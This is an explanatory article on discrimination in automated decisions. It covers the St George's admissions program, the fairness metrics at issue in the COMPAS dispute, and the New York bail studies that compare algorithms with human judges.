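# Fair algorithms and training data as remedies for discriminatory AI decisions, measured against human decision-makers

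## How automated decisions discriminate, and what they are compared with

Many organisations use computer programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Courts use these programs to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, employers to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Most are now built with machine learning, which finds patterns in a large set of past cases and applies them to new ones. The results can be worse for one protected group than for another. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Developers have tried several ways to correct this. How well a correction works depends partly on what the program is compared with, because people made these decisions before programs did, and people discriminate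 too.

### The admissions program at St George's

The problem is older than machine learning's present success. In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,500 applications a year, and its assessors rejected three-quarters of them without an interview. About 70 per cent of those interviewed were made an offer, so the initial screening largely decided who received one. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and wrote a program to imitate them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but also hoped that a program would remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human panel, and their decisions agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

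The application form had no question about race. The program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name. Women lost three points on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found that as many as 60 applicants a year might have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. An education minister reported in a written answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had earlier rejected.

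Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, a medical journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, thought the program was no worse than the panel, since it passed on the selectors' existing prejudice and added none of its own. The agreement figure is weaker support for this than it looks. Lowry and Macpherson put the number of applicants at 2,000 a year, so if the program and panel agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of them, they still differed on 100 to 200 people, who could include all 60 of the possible victims. The way Franglen built the program is better evidence. Franglen analysed the panel's choices and adjusted the rules until the output matched. When colleagues queried the rules on names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on earlier admissions.

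About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School, which suggests that selection elsewhere may have been no fairer. But as Lowry and Macpherson pointed out, the make-up of a student body means little unless one also knows who applied, and the admissions system did not collect that information. The commission recommended that the form ask about racial origin from then on. One clear difference between St George's and its neighbours was that its selection rules were written as code, which the commission could read.

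### How discrimination gets in

Later accounts often present St George's as a case of machine learning. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes the old admission files as the program's training data, although Franglen wrote and tuned the rules by hand. The mechanism is much the same either way, since the program was built to match past decisions and reproduced whatever was wrong with them. The same study, drawing on a 2016 paper by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, sets out several other ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it.

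An automated system can discriminate because of its label, the recorded outcome that a developer trains it to predict. An employer may want to find good employees, but the developer needs something measurable, such as sales or punctuality. Suppose the employer picks punctuality, and people with an immigrant background are on average poorer, live further from the city centre and are delayed more often by late trains. The system will then rate them lower even if they do the job better. A sensible label can also lead to discrimination if the recorded outcome is really someone's earlier, biased judgement, as it was at St George's.

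The sample may also misrepresent the population. If police patrol an immigrant neighbourhood more heavily than others, they will record more crime there, and a system that learns from those records will direct more patrols to the same streets. Under-counting is also harmful. In Boston, volunteers used a phone app called Street Bump to report the condition of the roads as they drove. Since poorer people are less likely to own a smartphone, the city was less likely to learn about potholes in their areas (it has tried to correct for this). Much of the evidence on automated decisions has a related gap, known as selective labels, because outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker released, hired or approved. For example, a bank never learns whether the customers it refused would have repaid.

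The choice of inputs can also lead to discrimination. An employer who gives weight to a degree from a famous and expensive university will disadvantage racial groups whose members rarely attend one. Removing race itself from the data does not solve this, because other inputs, such as a postcode or surname, can act as proxies that indirectly reveal group membership. A 2009 study predicted the sexual orientation of Facebook users from their lists of friends. An organisation that wants to discriminate can also choose a proxy on purpose, which is harder to detect than an open rule.

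Barocas and Selbst concluded that, because many proxies carry information relevant to the decision, one can protect the group only by making all the decisions less accurate. Discarding useful inputs does reduce accuracy when the label is sound, but when the label is biased, the apparent loss of accuracy may only mean that the decisions match the biased label less closely.

### Measuring a difference between groups

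There are several ways to measure how unequal a system is. Suppose an employer uses a system to fill 80 interview places from 200 applicants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. Suppose also that we know exactly which applicants would do the job well, though in practice we never do. In Group A 60 would, and in Group B 40 would. The share of a group that would do the job well is its base rate, so the base rates here are 60% and 40%.

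| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | count | 45 | 24 |
| Qualified, refused | count | 15 | 16 |
| Unqualified, selected | count | 5 | 6 |
| Unqualified, refused | count | 35 | 54 |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ whole group | 50% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | unqualified selected ÷ all unqualified | 12.5% | 10% |
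| False negative rate | qualified refused ÷ all qualified | 25% | 40% |
| False positive share | unqualified selected ÷ whole group | 5% | 6% |
| Precision | qualified selected ÷ all selected | 90% | 80% |

The false negative rate probably matters most to a job applicant. A qualified member of Group B has a 40 per cent chance of being refused, compared with 25 per cent for an equally qualified member of Group A. The two false positive measures are easy to confuse, and here they give opposite results. An unqualified person is more likely to be selected in Group A (12.5 per cent against 10), but mistaken selections make up a larger share of Group B as a whole (6 per cent against 5) because Group B contains more unqualified people. Which mistake does harm also depends on the decision. Selection for an interview is a benefit, but selection for a fraud investigation is a burden, so in that case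 the people with a grievance are the false positives.

A system satisfies equalised odds if its false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group. The system in this example does not. A scoring system is calibrated if its scores match actual outcomes in every group, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the people given a score of 80 per cent turn out to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. The dispute over COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending, drew attention to this conflict.

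US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then justify the selection procedure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, applied this framework to hiring software in *Title VII and AI* (2023). The document discussed how employers might assess adverse impact in tools that use AI, but it did not have the force of law.

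With a ratio of 0.60, the invented system would fall well short of the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Part of the rule's appeal is that an inspector needs to know only who applied and who was selected, but this also means that it doesn't account for qualifications. A flawless selector, who never chose an unqualified person and gave every qualified one the same chance, would fill the 80 places with 48 people from Group A and 32 from Group B. The ratio would be 0.67, still below 0.80, because a larger share of Group A's applicants are qualified. A low ratio is therefore a warning sign that calls for a closer look at the reasons.

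The ratio's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to the Justice Department's summary, the office objected that employers faced liability for unequal results whatever their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race themselves. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027, although the National Law Review noted that this would not bind other agencies. Researchers can still use the ratio to describe a gap, whether or not a regulator acts on it.

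A developer who finds such a gap can intervene in three places:

- **The data.** Reweighting, for example, makes some training examples count more and others less, so that group and label no longer go together.
- **The training.** In constrained training the developer fits the model for accuracy while limiting a chosen difference between groups.
- **The decision rule.** The developer can leave the model as it is and set group-specific thresholds, which are different score cut-offs for different groups.

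### Two human standards

Suppose the employer makes one of these changes and the gap narrows. Whether the result is good enough depends on what it is compared with. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that it makes a difference whether one compares an AI system with the decisions people make in the real world, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with hypothetical decisions in a world without discrimination. The first comparison uses the actual human benchmark, which is the decisions that people in the same job make, bias included. The second uses a non-discriminatory benchmark, which is the decisions they would make if they treated equally qualified people the same whatever their group.

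The same 200 applicants can illustrate both standards. Suppose the first is the employer's recruiters, who would heavily favour Group A if left to themselves. The second is a fallible selector who rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants and accepts 10 per cent of unqualified ones, at the same rates in both groups. Each fills 80 places.

| Who decides | Selected from A (of whom qualified) | Selected from B (of whom qualified) | Impact ratio | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
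|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 60 (48) | 20 (16) | 0.33 | 20% | 60% |
| The system | 50 (45) | 30 (24) | 0.60 | 25% | 40% |
| Equal treatment | 46 (42) | 34 (28) | 0.74 | 30% | 30% |

The system selects 24 qualified people from Group B, compared with the 16 the recruiters would have selected, and it finds more qualified people overall, 69 compared with 64. The gap between the groups' false negative rates falls from 40 percentage points to 15. Equal treatment would have given interviews to four more qualified people in Group B, so the system still discriminates by the second standard. Both an employer who advertises the improvement and a critic who objects to the remaining gap could be quoting the figures correctly.

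The case for the actual human benchmark is practical. Somebody has to choose the 80 people, and if the employer abandons the system, the recruiters will choose them again and eight qualified members of Group B will lose their interviews. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, makes the related point that algorithms might still do better than human decision-makers, many of whom discriminate. However, the benchmark is easiest to meet where people have discriminated most, so an employer with very prejudiced recruiters could install a very discriminatory system and truthfully call it an improvement.

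Those who prefer the non-discriminatory benchmark argue that a person the system rejects is no better off for learning that a recruiter would probably have done the same. Anti-discrimination law also tends to favor this benchmark. The same article explains that under the European Convention on Human Rights, a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent, unless it has an objective and reasonable justification. St George's program roughly matched the human panel, so it did about as well by the first standard, but the commission still found the school guilty of discrimination. A program's discrimination may also last longer, since a panel changes its members and may change its mind, while a program applies the same deductions every year until someone rewrites it. However, no real panel decides as the ideal selector does, so holding only the system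 to that standard can leave a worse human process in place.

Both benchmarks are also hard to observe. The first requires knowing what people would have decided in the same cases. Researchers estimate this by comparing judges who see similar defendants, or by sending employers matched applications under different names. The second requires knowing who is actually qualified, but the records may contain only earlier selectors' opinions. If the invented employer used the recruiters' choices as the label, the recruiters would appear to make no mistakes. At least eight of the qualified people whom the system selected from Group B would count as errors, and the improvement would look like a loss of accuracy. St George's used this kind of test in its 1979 trial, judging the program by its agreement with the panel.

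## The COMPAS score: why measures of equal treatment conflict

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, now Equivant, was called Northpointe when the dispute over the tool began. Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on forensic risk tools, these include whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software, which does not use race as an input, converts the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

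### What ProPublica and Northpointe each found

The dispute started in 2016 in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The nonprofit news organisation ProPublica tested them in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, called a flag below. The table gives its counts for Black and white defendants.

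| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended not to be flagged.

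Northpointe replied that a flagged Black defendant and a flagged white defendant were about equally likely to reoffend, a property known as predictive parity (last row of the table). Individual scores also corresponded to similar reoffending rates for both races, so a judge had no reason to read a score differently depending on the defendant's race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 61 per cent of Black defendants.

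ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who used the product, and that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see things very differently. The gap widened when its reporters counted only high scores as flags, a stricter threshold than the one some critics had thought too low. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. A decade later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both parties were right because they measured different things.

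### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The flag catches all of these except the false negatives, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, where PPV is the precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

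FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants in Broward County, the false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45 per cent. For white defendants, it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23 per cent. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so any difference in p makes their false positive rates differ.

Suppose 40 per cent of Group Y and 50 per cent of Group X reoffend. For Group Y, a tool has a precision of 60 per cent, a false negative rate of 40 per cent and a false positive rate of 27 per cent. The developer can match any two of these three measures in Group X, but the third will then differ.

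| What Group X shares with Group Y | Precision in X | False negative rate in X | False positive rate in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | 60% | 40% | **40%** |
| Precision and false positive rate | 60% | **60%** | 27% |
| Both error rates | **69%** | 40% | 27% |

Chouldechova calculated from the Broward data that giving Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28 per cent to about 70 per cent, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ between the groups, because a small difference in precision allows a wide range of error rates.

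The choice matters because a flag could lengthen a defendant's sentence. If it added ten months, then at Broward's error rates Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not. Among defendants who would reoffend, Black defendants would also serve about two months more on average.

Unequal base rates make some gap unavoidable, but they do not show that all of it is justified. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimated that Black people's scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher than other people's, all else being equal. Neither estimate could adjust for the answers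 to the 137 questions, which are not in the public data. Some of the remaining difference may come from answers about family and friends, which could be proxies for race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score among people who go on to reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect.

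Let x be the average score of future reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated system, the average score in each group must equal the group's base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 1 and y is 0. Both sides are then zero whatever the base rate, but this requires every reoffender to have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

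Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Even if two groups have equal base rates, and so the same average risk, a single threshold will flag more of the group that has more people at the extremes.

The theorem applies whether a panel of judges or a computer produces the scores. This complicates the non-discriminatory benchmark. The ideal selector in the earlier hiring example made mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but 91 per cent of the people it selected from Group A were qualified, compared with 82 per cent from Group B. An employer using Northpointe's standard of fairness could have called that selector unfair.

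### Setting a different threshold for each group

A developer who decides to equalise the error rates can do it after training. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds as a test of discrimination and described how to meet it:

1. Collect past cases with a known score, group and outcome.
2. For each group, try every possible threshold. Record the false positive rate at each one, and the share of true reoffenders it catches.
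3. Plot these pairs of numbers, which form one curve per group (a ROC curve).
4. Look for a point that lies on both curves. Each group then gets whichever threshold produces that point.
5. If there is no good shared point, give at least one group two thresholds. Flag everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and flip a weighted coin for the people in between.

The coin is necessary because a threshold controls both error rates at once. Lowering it catches more reoffenders but also flags more people who would not reoffend. If the score predicts better for one group than for the other, there may be no thresholds that give both groups the same error rates, except those that flag nobody or everybody. Randomising some decisions for the better-predicted group makes its predictions worse, until its error rates match the other group's.

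ProPublica's counts can give a rough idea of the effect of equalising error rates, if we treat COMPAS as a yes-or-no flag and ignore the ten-point score. The most accurate rule with equal error rates would remove the flag from a random 15 per cent of flagged Black defendants and add one to a random 19 per cent of unflagged white defendants. Both error rates would then be 38 per cent in both groups. Overall accuracy would fall from 65 to 62 per cent, and precision for white defendants from 59 to 51 per cent. Using the full score would limit the random changes to people between two score thresholds.

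This rule would flag about 300 white defendants by chance, which is hard to defend to any of them. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that such rules treat similar people differently, since the odds jump at each threshold and two people with the same score can face different odds because of their race. Equalising only one of the two error rates avoids the lottery, because it needs just one fixed threshold per group. Hardt and colleagues defended equalising both rates because it gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group their system predicts worst. A system with equal error rates can perform only as well as it does for that group.

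### The cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what would be lost by equalising the false positive rate alone. Using data on 3,377 Broward defendants, they trained their own model, without using race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30 per cent of defendants. The safest rule used one threshold for everyone, and it detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants who would not have gone on to commit a violent offence, it detained 32 per cent of those who were Black and 14 per cent of those who were white.

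Closing that last gap required a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white defendants. Released defendants would then commit an estimated 7 per cent more violent crime, and 14 per cent of the people in jail would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Detaining the same share of each race instead would raise violent crime by an estimated 9 per cent.

These estimates compare rules with the best rule the researchers could build, not with what Broward's judges did. A rule with equal false positive rates might be 7 per cent worse than the best rule and still safer than the judges' decisions, but the researchers did not test this. The estimates also rely on selective labels, because only people who were out of jail could reoffend.

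Corbett-Davies and colleagues leaned towards the single threshold, partly because American courts would probably be very sceptical of race-dependent thresholds. But they also showed that a single threshold can hide deliberate discrimination. Suppose that 20 per cent of each race reoffends and that a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30 per cent. A malicious developer sorts Black defendants accurately into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but gives every white defendant a score of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated for both races, but the court detains only Black defendants. To detect this, an inspector has to examine how the developer built the score.

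The researchers also suggested ways to soften the conflict. Better data would reduce errors for everyone, and a court could replace detention with supervision in the community, so that a false positive does less harm. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) develops a similar idea in theory. The impossibility results assume that people's behaviour is fixed, but if people respond to the stakes, a policymaker can adjust them until equal error rates and equal precision are compatible. This is much less useful to a county that has to work with its current base rates.

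### Rearrest as a biased label

All of these figures treat rearrest as reoffending. Chouldechova pointed out that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the comparison between groups may be wrong.

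Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants reoffended, but police caught 85 per cent of the Black reoffenders and only 65 per cent of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51 and 39 per cent, as in Broward County, even though the real rates were equal, and the scores would only look calibrated. If 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of 7 were rearrested, about 92 per cent of them would have reoffended, compared with about 72 per cent of Black defendants with the same score. This possibility cannot be ruled out from arrest records alone.

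The objection is weaker for serious crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite earlier research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences was consistent with reports from victims and from offenders themselves. This is a good reason to trust their violent-crime estimate more than the figures for all rearrests, which include minor offences.

Heavier policing can also distort the inputs, because it gives people longer records. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) constructs an example in which 3 per cent of people in each of two groups commit a rare violent crime. The groups differ only in that people who will not commit the crime have more recorded risk factors if they belong to the more heavily policed group. Of the people given the same high-risk flag, 11 per cent commit the crime in that group, compared with more than 50 per cent in the other. A more reliable label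 would not fix this, because the distortion is in the inputs.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the original two-year data set mistakenly included some reoffenders who had been scored too recently. The true two-year reoffending rate was 36 per cent, not 45. The error rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still held, but the precision figures were too high. With the same error rates, Chouldechova's formula puts overall precision at about 52 per cent instead of 61, which means that nearly half of the people flagged would not have been rearrested within two years.

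### How well people predict reoffending

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 65 per cent. Their predictions were no fairer than the software's and differed markedly between Black and white defendants. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

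The result attracted attention because most earlier research had found that statistical tools predict better than people. Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the earlier study's design had helped its participants. Those participants saw only a few useful facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so overestimating the risk did little harm to their accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) varied these conditions with 645 participants. The table shows the share of correct predictions on the Broward data.

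| Outcome to predict | People told the result each time | People not told | COMPAS | Always predicting "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

In the original conditions, Lin and colleagues got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid. When the outcome was rare, people did much worse, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate, but anyone could match that by predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime.

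A fairer test is whether a method can rank people by risk. Lin and colleagues tested this with 1,954 people on probation, 9 per cent of whom went back to prison, and gave the participants ten further facts about each person, such as their work and drug use. The half that the participants rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, when chance would give 50. The LSI-R, another widely used risk tool, reached 74 per cent, and the researchers' own model reached 80. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but hardly improved the participants'.

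Judges work in conditions closer to the harder versions of the test. They often don't learn what happened to the people they released, and they see lawyers' statements and the defendant's manner in court, which may distract them. This suggests that a statistical tool would usually predict better than a judge, but the participants in both studies were members of the public answering online. The follow-up measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether people's errors fall more unequally on Black and white defendants than a tool's do.

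## Bail in New York City: judges and an algorithm held to one standard

New York City's court records cover hundreds of thousands of real bail decisions, so they allow a closer comparison than those experiments, whose volunteers were not judges and worked from a few lines of text. Shortly after an arrest, a bail judge holds a hearing that usually lasts a few minutes and decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Judges are supposed to set aside guilt and punishment and release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Because the decision rests on a prediction, researchers can ask whether an algorithm would predict better than the judges, and whether it would treat Black and white defendants more equally.

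### Defendants whose behaviour nobody saw

Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. When the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, a researcher can check whether that person came back to court, but no such record exists when the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed. The researcher could estimate the outcome from released defendants with a similar charge and record. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the judge may have had a reason that is not in the file, such as the defendant's manner at the hearing. An algorithm that learns only from released defendants can make the same mistake.

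New York's system for assigning judges partly gets round this problem. Each of the city's five county courthouses assigns judges to shifts on a rotating calendar, and defendants appear before whoever is sitting soon after their arrest. Among people arrested at the same time and place, judges are therefore assigned almost at random. Some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge jails 20 of every 100 defendants and a strict one jails 35. Since the two see similar people, the lenient judge released people like the extra 15 whom the strict judge jailed, and their behaviour after release is on record.

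The method fails if stricter judges get riskier defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tested for this and found little relation between a judge's leniency and the defendants' age, charges or criminal records, although the result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual threshold for concern.

### Ranking defendants by predicted risk

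Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; final version 2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the rota to test how well judges predict. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race or sex. The algorithm predicted only whether a defendant would miss court, because New York law requires bail judges to consider only that risk. The researchers call missing court "crime" for convenience, so their headline reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates.

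Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released then missed court. To test whether judges had knowingly accepted this risk, the researchers compared judges of different leniency. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all the extra detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

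Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants per 100 and reduced missed court dates by 19 per cent. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by detaining about six more per 100 than the lenient judges did. This is the firmest result in the paper, because it only involves jailing people whom lenient judges had released.

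The best-known figures come from a larger simulation in which the algorithm re-ranks everyone. At the judges' own release rate, missed court dates would fall by about 25 per cent. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. They report that the gains held even under fairly extreme assumptions about information that was available to judges but missing from the data. In a national sample of 151,461 felony defendants, where the outcome also included rearrest, the gains were smaller, at 19 per cent less crime or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail.

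They also found that an "appropriately done" re-ranking could achieve these gains while significantly lowering the percentages of African-American and Hispanic people in jail. Other ways of ranking by risk may not achieve this.

Inconsistency seems to be part of the judges' problem. The researchers trained another model to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant, then ranked defendants for release by that prediction. The model had none of the judges' extra information, yet it outperformed them by a wide margin. Judges' departures from their usual pattern mostly made their predictions worse. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same number of New York decisions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

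The New York judges in this comparison already had some statistical help, since they received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist. The simulation assumed that the algorithm's ranking would decide every case. No real algorithm is likely to have that advantage, because judges who are only shown a score often depart from it.

### Comparing defendants who would behave the same way

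A lower percentage of Black people in jail doesn't show whether a rule treats similar defendants alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, measured that directly. They divided defendants into those who would commit misconduct if released and those who would not, which they call misconduct potential, and compared release rates for white and Black defendants within each group. If m is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, their measure is:

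Δ = (1 − m) × (white minus Black release rate among those who would not) + m × (white minus Black release rate among those who would)

A positive Δ means discrimination against Black defendants. Equalised odds requires both gaps to be zero, whereas Δ averages them, so opposite gaps could cancel out. Δ includes discrimination through race itself and through anything associated with race, such as a longer criminal record that results from heavier policing, so it does not adjust for the criminal record. When Arnold and colleagues made that adjustment for the judges, the measured gap shrank by 17 per cent, because the adjustment left out discrimination that worked through the record.

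Nobody knows which jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, but the formula needs only group averages. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true base rate. No judge does this, but some come fairly close, and the researchers extrapolate from them. For example, if judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants see misconduct among 30, 33 and 36 per cent of those released, a straight line through these points reaches 39 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent. The researchers do this separately for each race, mainly with a flexible curve that gives most weight to the lenient judges.

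To measure an algorithm's discrimination, they need four of these averages:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 0.346 | 0.436 |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release | 0.226 | 0.213 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the release rate among people who would commit misconduct, which is 0.226/0.346, or 65 per cent, for white defendants and 0.213/0.436, or 49 per cent, for Black defendants. The release rate among people who would not commit misconduct is the overall release rate minus the second row, divided by their share of defendants. The researchers set the algorithm to release 73 per cent of defendants, as the judges did. Its overall release rates for white and Black defendants differed by 10.4 percentage points, at about 78 and 68 per cent. Among people who would not commit misconduct, it therefore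 released (0.78 − 0.226)/0.654, or about 85 per cent, of white defendants and (0.68 − 0.213)/0.564, or about 83 per cent, of Black defendants.

The same arithmetic works for the judges and requires only the two base rates, because the records already show how many of the people the judges released then committed misconduct.

| Release rate | White, would commit misconduct | Black, would commit misconduct | White, would not | Black, would not |
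|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 65% | 49% | 85% | 83% |
| Judges | 59% | 53% | 86% | 82% |

Across 595,186 cases and 268 judges, Arnold and colleagues found that the algorithm's gap averaged 7.9 percentage points. In the 2022 paper, they estimated from the same cases that the judges' gap was 4.2 points. That is 62 per cent of the 6.8-point difference in release rates that remained after adjusting for the court and time of the hearing. (The judges' row above leaves out that adjustment and averages about 4.7.) About 87 per cent of judges had a gap that disadvantaged Black defendants. To close the judges' gap, the city would have had to release roughly 2,609 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more white defendants.

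By this measure, the algorithm discriminated nearly twice as much as the judges, even though race was not among its inputs. Almost all of its gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. Black defendants who would miss a court date are jailed more often than white defendants who would do the same, even if the algorithm's errors can be described mostly as leniency toward risky white defendants. The gap among everyone else is small and not statistically distinguishable from zero, so an auditor who checked only how often those people were jailed could miss the problem.

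### How the favourable result and this one fit together

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the racial make-up of the jail population under two systems, while Arnold and colleagues compared the treatment of two groups under one system. Suppose Black and white defendants are equal in number and equally risky, and judges jail 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white ones. A new rule jails 15 and 11. Half as many Black defendants go to jail, and their share of the jail population falls from 60 to 58 per cent. The rule clearly improves on the actual human benchmark, but it fails the non-discriminatory benchmark because Black defendants are still four percentage points more likely to go to jail than equally risky white ones.

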